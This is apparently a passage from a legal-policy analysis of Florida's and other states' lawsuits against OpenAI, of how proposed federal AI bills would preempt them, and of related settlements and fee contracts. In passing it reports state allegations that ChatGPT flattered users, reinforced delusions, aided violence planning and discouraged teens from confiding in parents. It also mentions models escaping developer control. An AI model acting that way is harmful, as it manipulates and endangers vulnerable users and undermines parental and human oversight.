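The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Florida State shooting and the suicides in the complaint do not meet this definition, so section 9 would hardly affect Florida's negligence and product-liability claims over them.

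Florida's claims about children are even safer. The bill preserves state laws and orders that protect minors from harm by AI systems, and it mentions age verification, parental controls and content that promotes self-harm. These make up most of what Florida accuses OpenAI of neglecting. The exception is not limited to general law, so Florida could also pass the parts of the AI Bill of Rights that concern minors.

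Most deception claims would survive as well, because FDUTPA applies to every business. A request that a judge make OpenAI publish more about the danger of losing control of its models is less certain to survive. Unlike an order to stop telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, such an order would require disclosure about a catastrophic risk.

The request about new models is different because Florida wants OpenAI to stop developing them unless a third party approves their guardrails. Section 9 covers any requirement that a developer get outside "approval as a condition of, or in connection with, the development" of a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risks. Florida's warnings about water supplies, power grids and human extinction make that connection hard to deny. Because the bill forbids any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", Florida could not use Sprietsma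 to argue that a court order falls outside the bill.

Florida's best reply is that the bill exempts generally applicable laws and orders "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". Nuisance law doesn't single out AI developers, and every injunction names a defendant, so exempting "orders" would mean little if an order lost the exemption just by naming OpenAI. An order against false advertising would look much the same for a car dealer, but an order about how to build AI models targets what AI developers do, so a court would probably side with OpenAI on the latter. Although the FRONTIER Act is narrower overall than the June draft, it would more reliably block Florida's most ambitious request.

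If Florida asked for an unconditional halt instead, section 9 of the bill might not cover the order, because a halt is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. OpenAI would then have to argue that the halt conflicts with section 8, which lets the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary's first order would expire after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and then challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Section 8 is the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds. It does not mention the states, but a judge could still find that an open-ended halt by a county court would defeat the limits Congress had set.

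The meaning of "new" in section 9 could also be disputed, because Florida could say that a 1973 consumer statute imposes no new obligation. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the clause is aimed at safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed, so "new" probably does not mean "later than this act". It may mean an obligation that a developer would not otherwise have, which an order requiring outside approval would create.

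Section 9 has no expiry date and no rule for pending cases. It would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their first safety plans. During that year, states could not enforce their own rules on the same subjects, and the main federal replacement would not yet apply.

In return, state attorneys general who opt in could receive incident reports and sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Uthmeier could then seek penalties against OpenAI for hiding a serious incident without stretching nuisance law. But because he would be suing under a federal statute, OpenAI could probably have the case heard in federal court, which it failed to achieve in September.

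### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

In September, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a stronger bill in the Senate but had published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and others who knew about the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

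Without a text, it is unclear whether "state AI laws" would include a consumer statute that Florida uses against a chatbot company. If Congress made the duty of care the only duty that developers owe, it might eliminate Florida's negligence claim, but if it left state claims in place, Florida could use the federal duty as evidence of what a careful company does. Florida built an FDUTPA count on COPPA, but it could not easily do the same with the new duty, because FDUTPA borrows other consumer laws only as they stood in July 2017. Florida's order on new models would be most at risk, because a state judge would be deciding the same thing as the federal officials.

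On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would require safety plans and incident reports from leading developers. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, whose party mostly favors preemption, said the bill would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

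The sponsors were still collecting advice on the text in November. If they write it as Jacobs describes, all of Florida's claims should survive. The halt on new models would still be at risk because the outline would let the federal government stop dangerous models in an emergency. OpenAI could argue, as it could under the FRONTIER Act, that Congress wanted one official to make that decision. The sponsors could prevent this argument by stating in the bill that states may also restrain a model.

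### Florida's claims under each proposal

The table below lists the predicted effect of each proposal on Florida's main claims if Congress passed it as its sponsors have described it. The entries for the Senate draft are guesses because no one has published its text yet.

| Florida's claim or request | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive advertising | Survives | Survives, except perhaps for orders to disclose catastrophic risks | Probably survives | Survives |
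| Data from children under 13 | Survives | Survives under the exception for minors | Probably survives | Survives |
| Negligence and product liability | Survives | Survives for the shootings and suicides | Depends on whether the federal duty of care replaces state duties | Survives |
| Public nuisance, for harm from ChatGPT | Survives | Mostly survives | Unclear | Survives |
| Order requiring outside approval of new models | Close case | Probably blocked | Probably blocked | Probably survives, if the text lets states act too |

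A new federal statute could also weaken the FDUTPA counts indirectly, because FDUTPA exempts conduct that federal law specifically permits. If Congress let officials approve particular models for release, OpenAI could claim the exemption for those models. That argument would be weak under the FRONTIER Act, because a favorable audit is not permission to release a model.

Child-safety legislation may threaten Florida's suit more than any of these bills would. Stan reports that Cruz canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on protecting children online. A federal child-safety law could have its own preemption clause, which would apply to Florida's strongest claims rather than its weakest one.

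### The case for a federal standard

Obernolte and Trahan argue in a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that the risks of AI cross state lines and that rules will last only if both parties write them.

Bullock argues that states lack the staff and expertise to supervise AI developers. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits, but the developers choose and pay the auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones. California requires developers to publish safety plans, and Bullock writes that Musk's company xAI complies with a minimal document that the state has no realistic way to improve.

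His argument applies even more strongly to Florida's motion, because a Highlands County judge would have to set standards for OpenAI's guardrails without an agency's help. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both create a system for setting them.

Bullock adds that without a federal statute, the government improvises. On June 12 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. The company got no hearing first. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would replace that kind of action with written findings, deadlines and court review.

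### Objections to preemption

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the June draft from industry, civil society and labor groups. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued it would turn the minimum protections in state law into a national maximum. Steinhauser, whose group lobbies for AI regulation, said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

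Bullock supported most of the draft but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. He worried most about laws that states had not written yet. AI is changing quickly, and states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. A broad ban might therefore keep the rules of 2026 in place just as the risks grew. The three-year limit only partly addresses this concern, because Congress could extend it.

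The FRONTIER Act meets many of these objections. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reports that Public Knowledge, a technology-policy group, now supports the bill because it leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. But Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

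The remaining dispute is mostly about whether states may act first against catastrophic risks. Florida's experience supports both sides. The state raised the dangers of OpenAI's agents in court while Congress was still negotiating, which is the role that supporters of state authority see for states. But it had to rely on nuisance law and on a judge who had no means of testing a model. If the federal government used its new powers, a narrow clause like section 9 would deprive Florida of little that it is likely to win. Bullock doubts that the government would use them at first, because the FRONTIER Act and the June draft both rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

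### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the leading issue in the campaign. It predicts that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

Every bill that Congress has not passed expires when the new Congress meets on January 3, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again. Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that let them decide when the Senate draft advances. Democrats will choose the committee chairs, call the hearings and decide which text the committees start from.

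A broad ban on state AI laws is now much less likely. Democrats have more power to insist on stronger rules, and a commission of House Democrats said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to McGuireWoods. But Democrats disagree on preemption. Trahan wrote a bill that preempts some state laws, while Jacobs and Beyer want one that preempts none.

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies. His administration has since become more willing to restrain AI developers, but its March recommendations asked Congress for more preemption than the FRONTIER Act contains. The bill would leave states free to regulate some AI development, and nothing in section 9 would stop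 them from penalizing a developer when someone else uses its model to commit a crime. Trump might accept it anyway as the most preemption he can get from a Democratic Congress. He has less reason to sign the SAFE AI Act, which would give companies new federal duties without relieving them of any state ones.

Delay in Congress favors Florida. Unless Trump and the Democrats agree on a bill, the Highlands County judge will decide the case under existing law, with no new statute to protect OpenAI. Any bill they do agree on will probably be narrow and leave most of Florida's claims alone. If it passes, OpenAI could ask the judge to reject the request about new models, or to lift any order already in force.

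## What happens when many states sue

At least eleven states sued OpenAI in under six months. Florida was the only one until October 14, 2026, when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits in their own state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, as Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes. Nine days later Texas sued OpenAI and Altman, also in state court, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November, calling the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

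### The October suits

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October complaints contain large identical passages and that the states share the same lawyers. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

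The eight states followed Florida in suing in state court under general consumer statutes and centering their cases on children. Florida also pleaded negligence, product defects and fraud, whereas the new suits are mainly consumer-protection cases, according to Platformer. These states can therefore avoid most of the disputes over causation and over whether ChatGPT is a product. A complaint that relies only on state consumer law also gives OpenAI less reason to try to move the case to federal court than Florida's COPPA count did.

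OpenAI responds that in August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users go to ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. A low average can still include a small number of very heavy users, whom the states worry about most.

The states also want judges to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves, unless the company can ensure that those models share human values. This covers fewer models than Florida's September request, but the condition is harder to meet because there is no accepted test for human values, while an outside expert can approve a set of guardrails. A judge would also have to decide whether a model "improves itself" when engineers use it to write code for its successor. The request has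 the same legal weakness as Florida's, because it would regulate research outside the state.

### What New Mexico won from Meta

Platformer describes New Mexico's case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, as the template for the October suits. Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued in 2023, after his investigators created a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. He said sexual content and solicitations quickly flooded the account, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The state argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they weren't. In 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act.

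Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled on the public nuisance claim in August. He found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in a mental health crisis among the state's young people, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. The money goes into a fund to repair the harm, with $420 million for treatment and the rest for work such as prevention and screening. The two awards total $942 million.

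The order also contains safety measures that will last five years, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. Among other things, Meta has to:

- keep improving its tools for estimating users' ages in New Mexico
- try to build a model within two years that is better at identifying children under 13
- make it easier to report underage users
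- work with schools or a child-safety group on a portal where school administrators can flag accounts that seem to belong to children under 13

According to the state, Meta must also delete some accounts and personal data (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). Meta said it would appeal, so a higher court could still reduce the awards or change the order.

Torrez did not get everything he wanted. Biedscheid refused to make Meta change its recommendation algorithms because doing so could violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. That is a bad sign for Florida, which wants a judge to restrict OpenAI's research before any trial, since Biedscheid refused to order a redesign even after a jury verdict and a second phase of trial.

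A chatbot case would be easier for the states than New Mexico's case against Meta in some ways and harder in others. Section 230 should help OpenAI less than it helps Meta, because much of the danger on Instagram comes from other users' posts, but OpenAI's free-speech defense may be just as strong. Proving widespread harm will be harder. Researchers have studied teenagers and social media for more than a decade, but ChatGPT is much newer, and no court has found that it contributed to a statewide health crisis. The states therefore have a better chance of repeating the $375 million verdict, which concerned deception, than the $567 million order.

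Even Torrez thinks such cases have limits. After the August order, he complained that decades-old laws still restrict how his office can protect children online, according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026).

### How separate suits become a national rule

A state court in Iowa cannot write rules for Nebraska, but if enough states sue a company over the same conduct, it may end up accepting one set of rules for nearly the whole country.

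Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, so lawyers can bring parallel claims and reuse most of a complaint from one state in the next. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* made this point about an earlier suit by Kentucky. Each new case also makes it more likely that the company will lose at least once. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of winning each of eleven unrelated cases, its chance of winning all of them would be 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. The real cases share facts and legal arguments, so their results will tend to be correlated and the real chance is probably higher, but the company still has reason to worry that one jury will disagree with the others.

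A company that is sued has to hand over relevant records. A state that finds a damaging memo can often share it with other states unless a judge has ordered the parties to keep it confidential, and the memo may become public if the case reaches trial. Platformer reports that 42 states led by New York are also investigating OpenAI. New York has subpoenaed records on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and the policies that govern OpenAI's models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. Such records could give Florida the inside evidence that its complaint mostly lacks.

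By this point the company usually wants to settle with everyone on the same terms. Meta did so on August 26, a week after a federal trial began in California. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that it agreed to pay 48 states up to $18 billion over ten years. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives slightly different figures. If the court approves the deal, Meta will set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The limit would then cover teenagers in almost every state without any legislature having voted for it.

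The settlement's terms could also spread to Meta's competitors. Meta pays the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. This gives the states a financial reason to pursue those two companies, and Levy notes that Meta quickly urged its rivals to adopt similar measures. OpenAI might want a similar clause, since it already objects to rules that would bind it alone.

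The terms would have to be different, though. A two-hour limit would have little effect on a chatbot that the average teenager uses for less than 15 minutes a day. A settlement with OpenAI would more likely cover age checks, alerts to parents and how ChatGPT responds to someone in crisis.

Finally, the company changes its product. It can sometimes do this state by state, as Meta can with its age tools in New Mexico. But running many versions costs money and makes mistakes more likely, so a rule that applies in most states often becomes the default everywhere. A promise about how to train a model would affect every customer from the start.

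A state can also refuse to join a settlement. Florida stayed out of the Meta settlement because Uthmeier considered it too weak, and he could do the same if OpenAI settled with other states. OpenAI would then have national rules to follow while Florida sought stricter ones in its Highlands County lawsuit.

The tobacco cases of the 1990s followed a similar course. In 1997 cigarette makers and state attorneys general agreed on a national deal that needed an act of Congress, but the bill failed in the Senate the next year. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also agreed to stop using cartoon characters in their marketing and to end most outdoor advertising. Florida had made its own deal a year earlier. In the opioid cases, a settlement completed in 2022 required three drug distributors to pool their shipment data so that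 an independent monitor could spot suspicious orders. States had much stronger evidence in both sets of cases than they have against OpenAI, because cigarettes and opioids had killed hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI therefore has less reason to pay a huge settlement, though it might agree fairly easily to safeguards it already offers.

### OpenAI's own plan for the states

OpenAI has also been trying to create national rules through state law, by lobbying for statutes it can accept. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the plan "reverse federalism". Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, describes it as a backup for the industry's stalled campaign in Congress. If several large states pass nearly identical laws, developers can follow one standard even though Congress has not enacted it.

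In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says California, New York and Illinois have started to do this. He wants other states to copy the core of their laws, which he describes as published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on child safety and parental controls, Forkast reported.

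OpenAI's method has changed more than its goal since March 2025, when it asked for relief from state AI bills and Lehane warned that "overly burdensome state laws" would help China, according to Fortune (2025). The company still wants one predictable set of rules, and Lehane still calls a federal framework "essential". Matching state laws could help bring about that framework, since they would give Congress a tested text to copy that OpenAI already supports.

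That last point is also the main reason for suspicion, because a company that helps choose the model law can favor duties it already meets. Still, audits and incident reports are real obligations, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to promote them.

Lawsuits interfere with the plan because OpenAI cannot negotiate a court order with legislators. OpenAI's support for California's bills did not keep the state from suing it two months later. Lehane's essay suggests that the company would oppose Florida's demand for control over new models, because he argues that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. But he also says that states should keep experimenting with youth protection, which Florida could quote in support of its claims about children.

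### The case for enforcement by states

The best argument for these suits is that states can hold a company to account without waiting for Congress. As the privacy group EPIC says, no law exempts AI. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that attorneys general are newly willing to act quickly against AI developers. Attorneys general can also force a company to produce records and answer questions under oath, which a legislature rarely does before it passes a bill.

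Litigation is only relatively quick, however. New Mexico needed about three years to get its judgment, and the appeal will take longer. OpenAI may have replaced its current models several times before any of the eleven states reaches that stage.

Inconsistent orders are a real risk, more because judges would read vague terms differently than because the orders would directly contradict each other. One court might accept a user's stated birth date as an adequate age check while another demanded an identity document. OpenAI could usually obey both by following the stricter order, but the strictest state would then set policy for everyone else, which is close to what the White House fears from 50 sets of rules. That seems tolerable for product warnings or parental controls. It is a much bigger problem for limits on developing new models, because no other state could choose differently.

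Another concern is that elections may motivate these suits. Florida and six of the eight states that sued on October 14 were due to elect an attorney general on November 3. Suing an unpopular industry is good publicity, and a candidate gets the headlines long before a judge decides whether the case has merit. But members of Congress also run for office, and voters can at least remove an attorney general who wastes public money. The timing is also weaker evidence of an electoral motive than it looks, because Iowa was preparing a possible suit by April 29, when its attorney general's office asked for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave (*Retention of Special Counsel*, 2026).

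### Private lawyers and Florida's contract with Keller Postman

Iowa wanted to pay that firm a contingency fee, a share of whatever the state won, saying the claims were new and complex and would take extensive resources. Florida's attorney general also has limited resources. Legislators had cut about 7% of the office's budget, and it had dozens of vacancies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boies Schiller, Cooper & Kirk Team Up With Republican Florida AG*. A contingency contract lets a state sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars without paying lawyers by the hour for years.

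Florida hired the Chicago firm Keller Postman on these terms. Garcia (2026) reports in *Attorney General James Uthmeier is raising hundreds of thousands* that the firm could earn up to $50 million. Florida law sets that ceiling for all such contracts, and also limits the fee to a falling share of the money recovered, as Florida Statutes' *Contingency fee agreements* sets out:

| Part of the recovery | Maximum fee |
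|---|---|
| First $10 million | 25% |
| $10 million to $15 million | 20% |
| $15 million to $20 million | 15% |
| $20 million to $25 million | 10% |
| Above $25 million | 5% |

On a $200 million recovery, the firm could earn at most $13.5 million, made up of $4.75 million on the first $25 million and $8.75 million on the rest. Its fee would reach the $50 million ceiling only if Florida recovered $930 million. These limits are modest compared with the roughly $3.4 billion that arbitrators awarded Florida's private lawyers in the tobacco case.

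The law does less to prevent favoritism. Keller Postman gave $50,000 to Uthmeier's fundraising committee in late February, about two months before he hired the firm. Garcia found no earlier campaign contribution by the firm in Florida. Ashley Keller, a founding partner, said that the gift and the contract were unrelated and that the firm supports candidates whose policies it likes. Garcia's account does not prove otherwise, but OpenAI could easily use the timing to attack the state's motives.

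Uthmeier must state in writing that a contingency contract is cost-effective and in the public interest, and his office must post the contract online. He is also supposed to invite competing proposals unless he decides that this is not feasible. Garcia reports in *An unelected attorney general is handing lucrative contracts to favored law firms* that his office used a no-bid contract for its suit against Snap. The firm in that case, Cooper & Kirk, had a similar contract with Iowa, so private lawyers can coordinate a campaign that no single state directs.

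The fee also creates the wrong incentive if the goal is safety. Keller Postman would earn a share of a large penalty but nothing from parental controls or a limit on new models. Uthmeier can reject a settlement that offers too much cash and too little protection, but that would go against his own lawyers' financial interest.
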